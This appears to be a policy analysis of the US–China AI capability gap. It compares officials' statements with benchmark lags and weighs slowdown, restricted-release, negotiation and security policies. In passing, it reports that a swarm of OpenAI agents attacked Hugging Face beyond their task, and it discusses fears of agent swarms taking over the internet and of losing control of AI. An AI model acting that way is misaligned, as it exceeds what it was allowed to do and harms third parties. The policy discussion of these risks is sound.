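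Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that Kimi K3 had surprised many people in Washington and that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Their surprise is some evidence that they had believed the lead was longer. But Kimi K3 was four to five months behind by Epoch's score, and CAISI had already placed GLM-5.2 level with an American model about six months older, in an assessment dated eight days before Kimi K3's launch. An official who knew of that assessment had little reason to be shocked by Kimi K3, even if the headlines about it were shocking.

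### The statements and the measurements

The table below compares officials' statements with the best measurement for the same date. The quotes from President Trump's 2026 remarks come from *Trump Says US Leads China Substantially in AI Race* (2026), Prokerala's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026) and ABP Live's *‘AI Could Kill Us...’*. The Siasat Daily's *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action* quotes the testimony of Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser.

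Most of the lags come from Epoch's scores. Each of these lags is the age, on the day of the statement, of the American models that the best Chinese model on Epoch's list had matched. Epoch did not publish its index until late 2025, so officials could not have looked up the figures for earlier statements, though those figures still show how close China was.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Lag of the best Chinese models |
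|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Congress should fund "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence | No figure in months; DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model the same week |
| January 2025 | President Trump | DeepSeek's release should be "a wake-up call for our industries" | 2 to 4.5 months (Epoch) |
| March 2025 | Intelligence agencies | China plans to "displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030" | 4 to 6 months (Epoch) |
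| June 2025 | Sacks | "Maybe they're three to six months" behind | 3 to 4 months for Alibaba's Qwen3, released six weeks later (Epoch) |
| 30 September 2025 | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" | 5.5 to 6 months (Epoch) |
| January 2026 | Kratsios | "By 2024, that gap had begun to close significantly" | About 9 months (Epoch) |
| March 2026 | Intelligence agencies | China is "the most capable competitor" | 4 to 6 months for open-weight models (Epoch) |
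| 8 June 2026 | Sacks | Six to nine months (Fox Business's paraphrase) | 8 months (CAISI, in May) |
| 17 July 2026 | Sacks | Kimi K3 is "scoring at or near the frontier" | 4 to 5 months (Epoch) |
| 27 July 2026 | President Trump | "We're leading now China substantially in AI" | 5 to 6 months (Epoch) |
| August 2026 | President Trump | "I never want to underestimate China, but right now we're way ahead" | About 6 months (Epoch) |
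| September 2026 | President Trump | "leading China right now by a pretty good period. I would say a year" | 6 to 7 months (Epoch) |
| 20 November 2026 | Two House committees | Chinese models offer "near-frontier performance" | 3 to 7 months (private estimates) |

Most of these statements contain no number, so no test can contradict them. The intelligence agencies described a rank and an ambition. Congressional leaders mostly expressed worry. For example, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks warned in June 2026 that China was eroding the lead.

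The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers the inputs to AI as well as the models. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission judged that the gap in available computing power was still significant, mainly because of American export controls. That judgement fits the estimates of chip production, but it doesn't measure the gap between the models.

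### Claims that went beyond the government's own tests

President Trump's claim of a one-year lead is the clearest case of an official going beyond what the government had measured. CAISI has published two estimates of China's lag in overall ability, one of eight months and one of about six. In May it wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", and a year is 50% longer than that.

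The President's figure of a year is reasonable if he meant how long an unusually strong American model might stay ahead, since scaling01 forecast that Chinese developers would need about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview. But he said "right now", which describes the current lead. He gave no source for the figure and may have rounded up.

His other claims are harder to fault. In August he called the United States "way ahead", and at the United Nations in September he said it led "by a lot", according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. Someone could reasonably call that "a lot", even though it amounts to a lead of only eight months.

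Lutnick's statement is accurate about DeepSeek but misleading about China as a whole. He was introducing a CAISI report that he called an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", but DeepSeek was the only Chinese developer CAISI had tested for it. Two months later, CAISI wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking showed "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more companies working at the country's frontier.

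Gina Raimondo, an earlier Commerce Secretary, also overstated the lead in AI. In December 2023 she told a defence forum that America was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and chip design. The longest AI lag on Epoch's index since 2023 is 14 months, though a couple of years was not an exaggeration for chips.

Sacks's estimates were closer to the record than those of the other officials. CAISI's figure of eight months falls within the range he gave in June 2026, and his June 2025 estimate was close to the gap that Epoch's scores later showed for Qwen3. He told Americans plainly that the lead was short more than a year before Kimi K3 was released.

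### Independent tests and borrowed numbers

Officials who relied on CAISI look somewhat too confident when compared with private measurements. Epoch put the average lag for open-weight models in early 2026 at four to six months, which is at or below the bottom of Sacks's range. The difference comes from the choice of tests, and nothing suggests that Sacks picked the longer figure to mislead. The upper half of the range in Axios' report, nine to 12 months, has little support in any broad measurement after 2024. The lag came close to that only for DeepSeek alone or in the weeks around the turn of 2026.

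Kratsios erred in the other direction. The lag did shrink between 2023 and the end of 2024, as he told Congress. But when he warned in January 2026 that it was narrowing, it had been growing for half a year.

People sometimes cite official sources for estimates that those sources don't state. In July, McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said China was six to eight months behind. He cited the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and the US CAISI for a lag of about six months in hacking. The assessment's text gives no lag in months, but it includes a chart from which a reader could estimate one, with a wide margin of error.

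Former officials can speak more freely, but their estimates still differ. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead "somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). At the same event Ylli Bajraktari, who heads the Special Competitive Studies Project, agreed that American models were ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Sullivan's estimate is close to the measurements. "Neck and neck" doesn't describe frontier models, though it may describe the wider competition in technology.

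### What secret evidence could change

Officials may know that the lead is shorter than any public test shows. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report on Chinese models has a classified annex, but the public can't check whether it covers the lead. The public annexes cover state support for developers and Z.ai's links to the Chinese military, and the classified one may cover the same topics.

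Secret evidence could make the American lead look shorter or longer. An intelligence agency might have found a strong Chinese model that its developer never announced, or a theft of American weights. But the government also sees American models that the public can't use, such as Mythos Preview. An official who compares such a model with the best Chinese release will estimate a longer lead than outsiders do, and may be right.

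The House committees' wording is weak evidence that they didn't know of any Chinese parity with American AI. They wanted tougher action against Chinese AI, and evidence that China had already caught up would have helped their case. They could have hinted at such evidence without giving details, but they described "near-frontier" performance and "apparent progress" that rested largely on American models. This doesn't rule out secret evidence of parity, since secrecy rules might forbid even a hint, but no public evidence supports the claim that officials are hiding a shorter lead.

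### Qian's case that Americans exaggerate China's closeness

Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI at the British institute GovAI, makes the opposite criticism. She argues that tests have consistently shown Chinese models months behind, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. She thinks they lump together many things that have little to do with the frontier, including inputs such as talent, electricity and data, and uses such as sales, downloads of open-weight models and adoption by industry.

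Qian disputes the common assumption that China's surveillance and huge online population give its developers more data to train on. She argues that developers in both countries pre-train on largely the same internet, where Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the content. Apps such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another. Post-training needs specialised material, which raw data can't easily supply, and China's industry for producing it is young.

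She finds that such beliefs come from mistaking plans for achievements, resources for usable capability, and single examples for the whole picture. A hurried reader could make the first mistake with the intelligence agencies' sentence about 2030, taking the Chinese strategy it reports for a forecast.

Qian thinks the deeper cause is psychological. Since the shock of DeepSeek R1, people have suspected that benchmarks miss something or that China has a hidden advantage, and they notice evidence that confirms this fear. If so, a longer lead would not reassure them, because they would find another area in which China seemed to be winning.

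The coverage of Kimi K3 fits her account well, and Kratsios's testimony also fits it. In the week of the model's release, journalists wrote that China had erased the US lead or cut it to weeks. The Korea Times reported that the model had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's ranking by mid-September. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence's finding of a 3 per cent gap made headlines, but only three of the top 15 models on the same benchmark were Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

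Her account is less convincing when applied to the President, who said repeatedly in 2026 that the United States was far ahead. It also treats general ability at the frontier as what matters, which is right for her question of whether the country could risk slowing down. But a lag of several months won't reassure a bank worried about attackers using GLM-5.3. Her claims about motives come from conversations in Washington and from reading other people's arguments. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials who know the measurements are less anxious than those who don't.

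China closed most of its 14-month lag of 2023 in under two years, which also gives people who worry about the US lead a better case than Qian allows. Samm Sacks, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told The Korea Times that the gap is "narrow and fragile", which is consistent with every measurement Qian cites.

### Being ahead and in danger at once

Officials often stress the lead and the threat together. President Trump said in September that America was leading and that he wanted it to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reported that on the same day House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but feared losing the American edge.

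These statements are consistent, since a leader can be overtaken, but they support the same policy whatever the tests show. In June, Sacks used a lead of six to nine months to argue against heavy regulation. In July, he thought Moonshot's Kimi K3 was at or near the frontier, and he still argued against heavy regulation. The federal approval process he objected to was only a proposal, so it can't have helped Moonshot. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that regulation was the reason.

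The House committees argue that Chinese models could be a threat however far they lag behind American ones. They compare the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and it worked. On this view, a model only has to be good enough to be widely adopted, and America could lose the market while still having the most advanced models. The worry is coherent, but people who hear "near-frontier" may take it for a claim about who is ahead.

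### Interests inside the government

Kratsios's account of the lead is favourable to the President he serves. He describes it as "comfortable" in 2020, the last full year of Trump's first term, and closing by 2024, the last full year of Biden's. Sullivan, who worked for the administration that introduced the chip controls of October 2022, credits the lead largely to America's access to advanced chips. He said that China makes about 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 per cent. The 4 per cent figure matches Epoch's estimate of Huawei's computing power, not its number of chips.

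Departments have their own reasons to describe the lead as long or short. Commerce has faced criticism over its export controls, and a long lead would suggest that they work, while an agency that wants money or new powers benefits from a short lead. Such motives may affect the wording of press releases more than the test results, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the scores.

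### Companies' estimates and what they stand to gain

Company executives' estimates are a poor guide to what officials believe, and they tend to suit the companies' business interests. In November 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote that China was "nanoseconds behind America". If that were true, banning chip sales to China would achieve little, and Nvidia would have a good case for resuming them. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who has no chip sales to China to defend, said in January 2026 that Chinese models might be a matter of months behind, which matches the test results.

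*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that on the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Anthropic was urging stricter export rules because Chinese rivals were catching up through distillation. Sacks cites the same narrowing gap as a reason for lighter rules.

Chinese open-weight models also threaten the prices closed developers can charge. After the release of Kimi K3, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who became OpenAI's head of strategy, complained that open models discourage investment in AI. He suggested that the administration's best move was to create legal uncertainty around using Chinese open models, but later said he had meant this as a prediction. Sacks accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting the government "to eliminate their open source competition", according to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley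 Over Kimi K3* (2026). But OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google that month in signing an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, so OpenAI's position is less clear than Sacks made it sound.

Chinese developers gain customers and investors by appearing close to the American frontier. Moonshot ranked Kimi K3 behind only two American models, and Alibaba claimed its Qwen3.8 Max was second only to Claude Fable 5. Moonshot was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong at the time, NDTV reported. Within two days of launching Kimi K3, it had to stop taking new subscribers because it was running short of computing power.

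## Security policies that assume a lead

Several American policies work only if the United States stays ahead in AI long enough to use its lead. China is probably six to seven months behind, but the gap could be as short as three months or as long as twelve. An error of that size would harm some of these policies much more than others.

### Time to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that American developers use part of their lead to improve models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, though the company had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers.

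Under his plan, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, an arrangement that would require an exemption from competition law. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* lists four levels of ambition for those agreements, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

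The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Alberto thought the West could adopt it without losing its lead, because China is too far behind. But the size of the lead limits how much a slowdown can delay American models. Suppose American developers work at half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Chinese close the gap by half a month every month, so a seven-month lead lasts 14 months. In that time the Americans make seven months of progress, so their next models are delayed by seven months. A gentler slowdown would last longer, but the total delay would still be seven months.

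| American lead | Time at half speed before China draws level | Delay gained | Share of the lead used by a six-week halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 46% |
| 7 months | 14 months | 7 months | 20% |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 12% |

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If China did not slow down, the United States would need a lead of one to two years to gain that time without falling behind. The lag on Epoch's index peaked at 14 months and has since stayed below a year.

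This suggests an answer to Qian's question about how large a lead would be enough: it has to exceed the planned delay plus a margin for measurement error. Kimi K3's lag could have been anywhere from just under four months to just over seven, so a cautious government would have relied on the lower figure.

The calculation supports Amodei's position better if Chinese developers also slow down, which ChinaTalk expects because they would have less to follow. Nobody knows how much they would slow down, but if they fell to three-quarters of their normal speed while the Americans worked at half speed, a seven-month lead would last 28 months and allow 14 months of delay.

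On 30 November a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), set out principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The company postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Recent broad measurements do not support a lead in the upper half of that range.

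Losing six weeks hurts Anthropic more than it hurts the United States, since OpenAI and Google can push the American frontier forward in the meantime. The pause in releases may also distort measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models. If Anthropic keeps improving models that the public can't use, Chinese models will seem to catch up even if they don't.

The New Indian Express objects that Amodei wants the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead. He can have both if China slows down more, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants chip export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres. But Qian found that the usual answer also included widening the lead by speeding up American development, which can't be combined with a slowdown. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against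 regulating the speed of AI development, and it will unless someone specifies how large a lead would be enough.

Other critics reject the plan altogether. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who called fear of AI a "hoax". If China lags by three months, the worry about helping it is reasonable, because a coordinated six-week halt would use up almost half the lead. But Beijing called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to shut China out of global AI governance.

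Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself, especially when the company making the proposal is winning the race. Amodei's second essay partly meets this objection because he wants regulators to be able to block training or release. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions, but calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". A stricter law would need a longer lead or an agreement with China.

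### Time to prepare defences

Anthropic and OpenAI offer their strongest hacking models only to approved customers, so that defenders can fix software before attackers get an equally good model. According to Chow, one of three hard questions facing Washington in July was how tightly to control access to American frontier models.

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET, a former OpenAI board member, gives the clearest account of what such a delay can achieve. It distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which keeps moving, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Training the best model costs more every year, but matching any given level of ability costs less. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer only a couple of years later. A government can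 therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but can't prevent it permanently.

Toner calls the delay an adaptation buffer. It starts when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. A government can lengthen the buffer by forecasting the capability earlier or slowing its spread a little. She wants governments to use the time to train critical infrastructure operators, get AI-based defences into common software, and plan for recovery from large attacks.

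Repairing software flaws takes months even when it goes well. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Customers then have to install the fix. Verizon's data breach report for 2024 found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix became available to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to exploit. About 8 per cent were still unrepaired after a year.

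Together, these figures suggest that half of the affected systems would still be vulnerable almost five months after a model found a flaw. With a three-month lag, a rival would have an equal model about when the fix came out. A seven-month lag would give defenders about four months to install the fix, and most would. A 12-month lag would give them nine months, though some systems would still be vulnerable.

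These timings are pessimistic, because a company can write an urgent fix in days and a browser can install it automatically. Three months may be plenty of time to patch Chrome, but it is much too short for a hospital scanner that nobody can switch off or a factory whose supplier has gone out of business.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers, because models such as GLM-5.3 can sometimes use it to write a working exploit. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Attackers with a good model could more often strike before users install a fix.

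The recent record is close to the three-month case, since GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits after about four months. On the slow schedule above, customers would have had one month to install a fix, but Verizon found that repairs only begin to pick up after about a month. Restricted release probably still helped, but it didn't give slower organisations enough time.

Some experts would respond by trying to block access indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and adding safeguards to stop malicious users from accessing dangerous capabilities. Toner was replying to their paper.

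The comparison with nuclear weapons weakens the case for this plan. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that they were enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. In Toner's version of the comparison, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb would keep falling until anyone with enough land came under suspicion.

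Her own approach can also fail because, as she accepts, the buffer may be too short or someone may find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument depends on how fast society can adapt, and adapting quickly is harder in biology than in software. She judged that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. Vaccines, disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment can take years, so even a 12-month lag would leave much of the work unfinished.

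### Whether a few months can become decisive

A lead of months would matter far more if AI systems did much of the research that improves AI, because the leader's models would help it pull further ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent apparently had something like this in mind when he said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Amodei says one reason not to stop developing AI is to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

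How much a lag matters depends on the pace of progress. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, a developer that is L months ahead will have a model that can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. With a doubling time of four months and a lag of seven months, the tasks would be 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, times as long. If a Chinese model could complete tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, an American one could complete tasks that take about 34 hours.

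| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.8 | 11.3 | 64 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Halving the doubling time squares the ratio between what the leading and trailing models can do. The lag could stay at seven months while that ratio grew from 3.4 to more than 11, and a government that tracked only the lag would miss the change.

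There is some evidence of acceleration. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers thought that help from AI accounted for much of the change. But AI handles well-specified tasks best, and choosing what to investigate may not have sped up as much.

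The effect would be larger if only the leader accelerated. Suppose the American doubling time falls to two months, the Chinese one stays at four, and the lag starts at seven months. After a year, American models can do tasks 27 times as long as Chinese models can. The lag as usually measured, by how long ago American models were at the current Chinese level, has grown only to nine and a half months, but Chinese developers would need 19 months to reach the current American level.

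If progress levels off, the advantage shrinks or disappears. If American models got stuck at 34-hour tasks, Chinese models that started at ten hours and kept doubling every four months would catch up in seven months. If both countries' models instead slowed to doubling every eight months once they reached 34 hours, a seven-month lag would eventually mean that American models could handle tasks only 1.8 times as long as Chinese models could.

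The strongest objection to a decisive lead is that Chinese developers could also use AI to speed up their research, and would follow the same accelerating path seven months later. To make the lead permanent, the Americans would have to do something in those seven months that China couldn't undo, such as disabling its data centres or fielding a new weapon. Most weapons take longer than that to build and test. Cyber operations are the most likely exception because they are faster.

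Experiments also limit how much AI can speed up research. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten, doing everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. But this limit would hurt China more, because it has fewer chips to run experiments on.

Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States to remain in control of AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, alliances and armies. Amodei's reply is to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement. He proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next generation, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version.

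The more useful a new model is, the more time developers lose by waiting to use it. They can still use the old one, so if the new model would have made research 20 per cent faster, a 90-day wait sets them back about 15 days. If it would have doubled the speed of research, the wait sets them back 45 days, or half of a three-month lead, and they would lose time again with each new generation. The speed limit would therefore cause the longest delays when models speed up research the most, which is the situation it is meant for. It would be hard to maintain for long unless China adopted a similar limit.

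### Bargaining power

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. Amodei wants Washington to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Both positions assume that the lead makes Beijing more willing to accept American terms.

The two governments have at least begun to talk about AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, they also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. InfoCom noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would tell the other.

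Bessent suggested that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The United States does not need to be ahead to discuss either subject. Both governments would suffer if a criminal gang used an AI model to attack banks, whichever country the model came from.

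A lead matters more in negotiations about slowing AI development, where a longer one is not always better. If China is three months behind, both sides would give up roughly the same amount in a joint freeze. If it is 12 months behind, a freeze would preserve a large American lead, and Beijing would probably refuse or demand something in return, such as chips. At seven months, the United States would have some leverage over the terms, but China would still have reason to think it could catch up without a deal.

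The New Indian Express describes a model, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a two-player race. In the case closest to Amodei's fears, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, the model implies that this danger ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it gets fewer chips.

Beijing's view of the danger and the length of the American lead might both affect whether it sprints during an American pause. Suppose Beijing values overtaking the United States at 100 points and gives a sprint a 30 per cent chance of success. It also sees a 10 per cent risk that the sprint ends in a loss of control, which it values at −200 points. The sprint is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 10 points, so Beijing goes ahead. That value would fall to −10 if Beijing came to value a loss of control at −400 points,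 or to −5 if a longer American lead cut the chance of success to 15 per cent.

So a lead can discourage a sprint, provided Beijing believes the United States will pause and not use the agreement to get further ahead. Both sides would want to check that the other was complying. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect from a distance. AI training is also hard to detect, since a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Toner sees some promise in building verification features into chips, but thinks they need much more technical work.

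Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage will deter states from trying to dominate through AI, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals would first launch covert cyberattacks on the project and, if necessary, bomb its data centres. The three believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are easy to attack.

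In this theory, a larger lead can raise the risk of attack. A rival three months behind might prefer to catch up, while one 12 months behind in a fast-accelerating race would have more reason to attack, and to attack early. Sabotage would also need to have lasting effects, and destroying one data centre would achieve little if the developer had copies of the weights elsewhere and could rent more chips.

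Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing what would provoke an attack. Nobody has defined an aggressive bid for AI dominance, and a rival could mistake an ordinary training run for one. Better security would increase that risk, because keeping Chinese spies out would also keep Beijing from seeing that a training run is ordinary. The theory is more convincing as a warning about what a desperate rival might do than as a plan for keeping the peace. Talks about what each side would consider threatening would be useful however far behind China is.

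### Policies that help at any lag

Stronger cyber defence is worth having whether China is three or 12 months behind, because attackers can already download capable models. A shorter lag makes the same work more urgent. The main drawbacks are the need for skilled staff and interruptions to service. Faster updates are also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines. Organisations that want to install fixes within days need spare systems to test them on, and small hospitals and water companies will probably need public money for that.

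Better protection of model weights also helps whatever the size of the American lead, though how much it helps preserve the lead depends on that size. Anthropic gave weight security as one of the two main reasons for its delay, and it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Suppose every American developer paused for six weeks to improve security, and a theft would erase the country's whole lead. With a seven-month lead, the pause would have to cut the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points to save as much of the lead, on average, as it used up. The required cut would be 12 points with a 12-month lead and 46 points with a three-month lead.

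That calculation leaves out the fact that good security also protects later models and keeps a thief from running a dangerous model without its safeguards. It is also based on a complete stop, although much of the security work can be done alongside research. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI, and did not need to halt the company to do so.

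Regular public measurement is the cheapest of these policies. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $10 per task on its highest setting, and at that rate running 15 benchmarks of 500 tasks each would cost about $75,000 per model. Finding people who can write good private tests is harder than finding the money, and the tests have to be replaced as they leak or become too easy. Detailed results would also show criminals which free model is best at hacking, so an agency may need to publish a lag in months and withhold the details.

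CAISI could publish that figure on a fixed schedule, with its margin of error and a forecast of how long Chinese developers will need to reach the current American level. The evaluators Amodei wants inside American companies could add the dates when unreleased models were finished, which outsiders now have to guess. The companies would be giving away commercial secrets, and the published estimates could show Beijing how far behind it is. But a government deciding whether it can risk a six-week delay needs a newer estimate than one from the previous summer.
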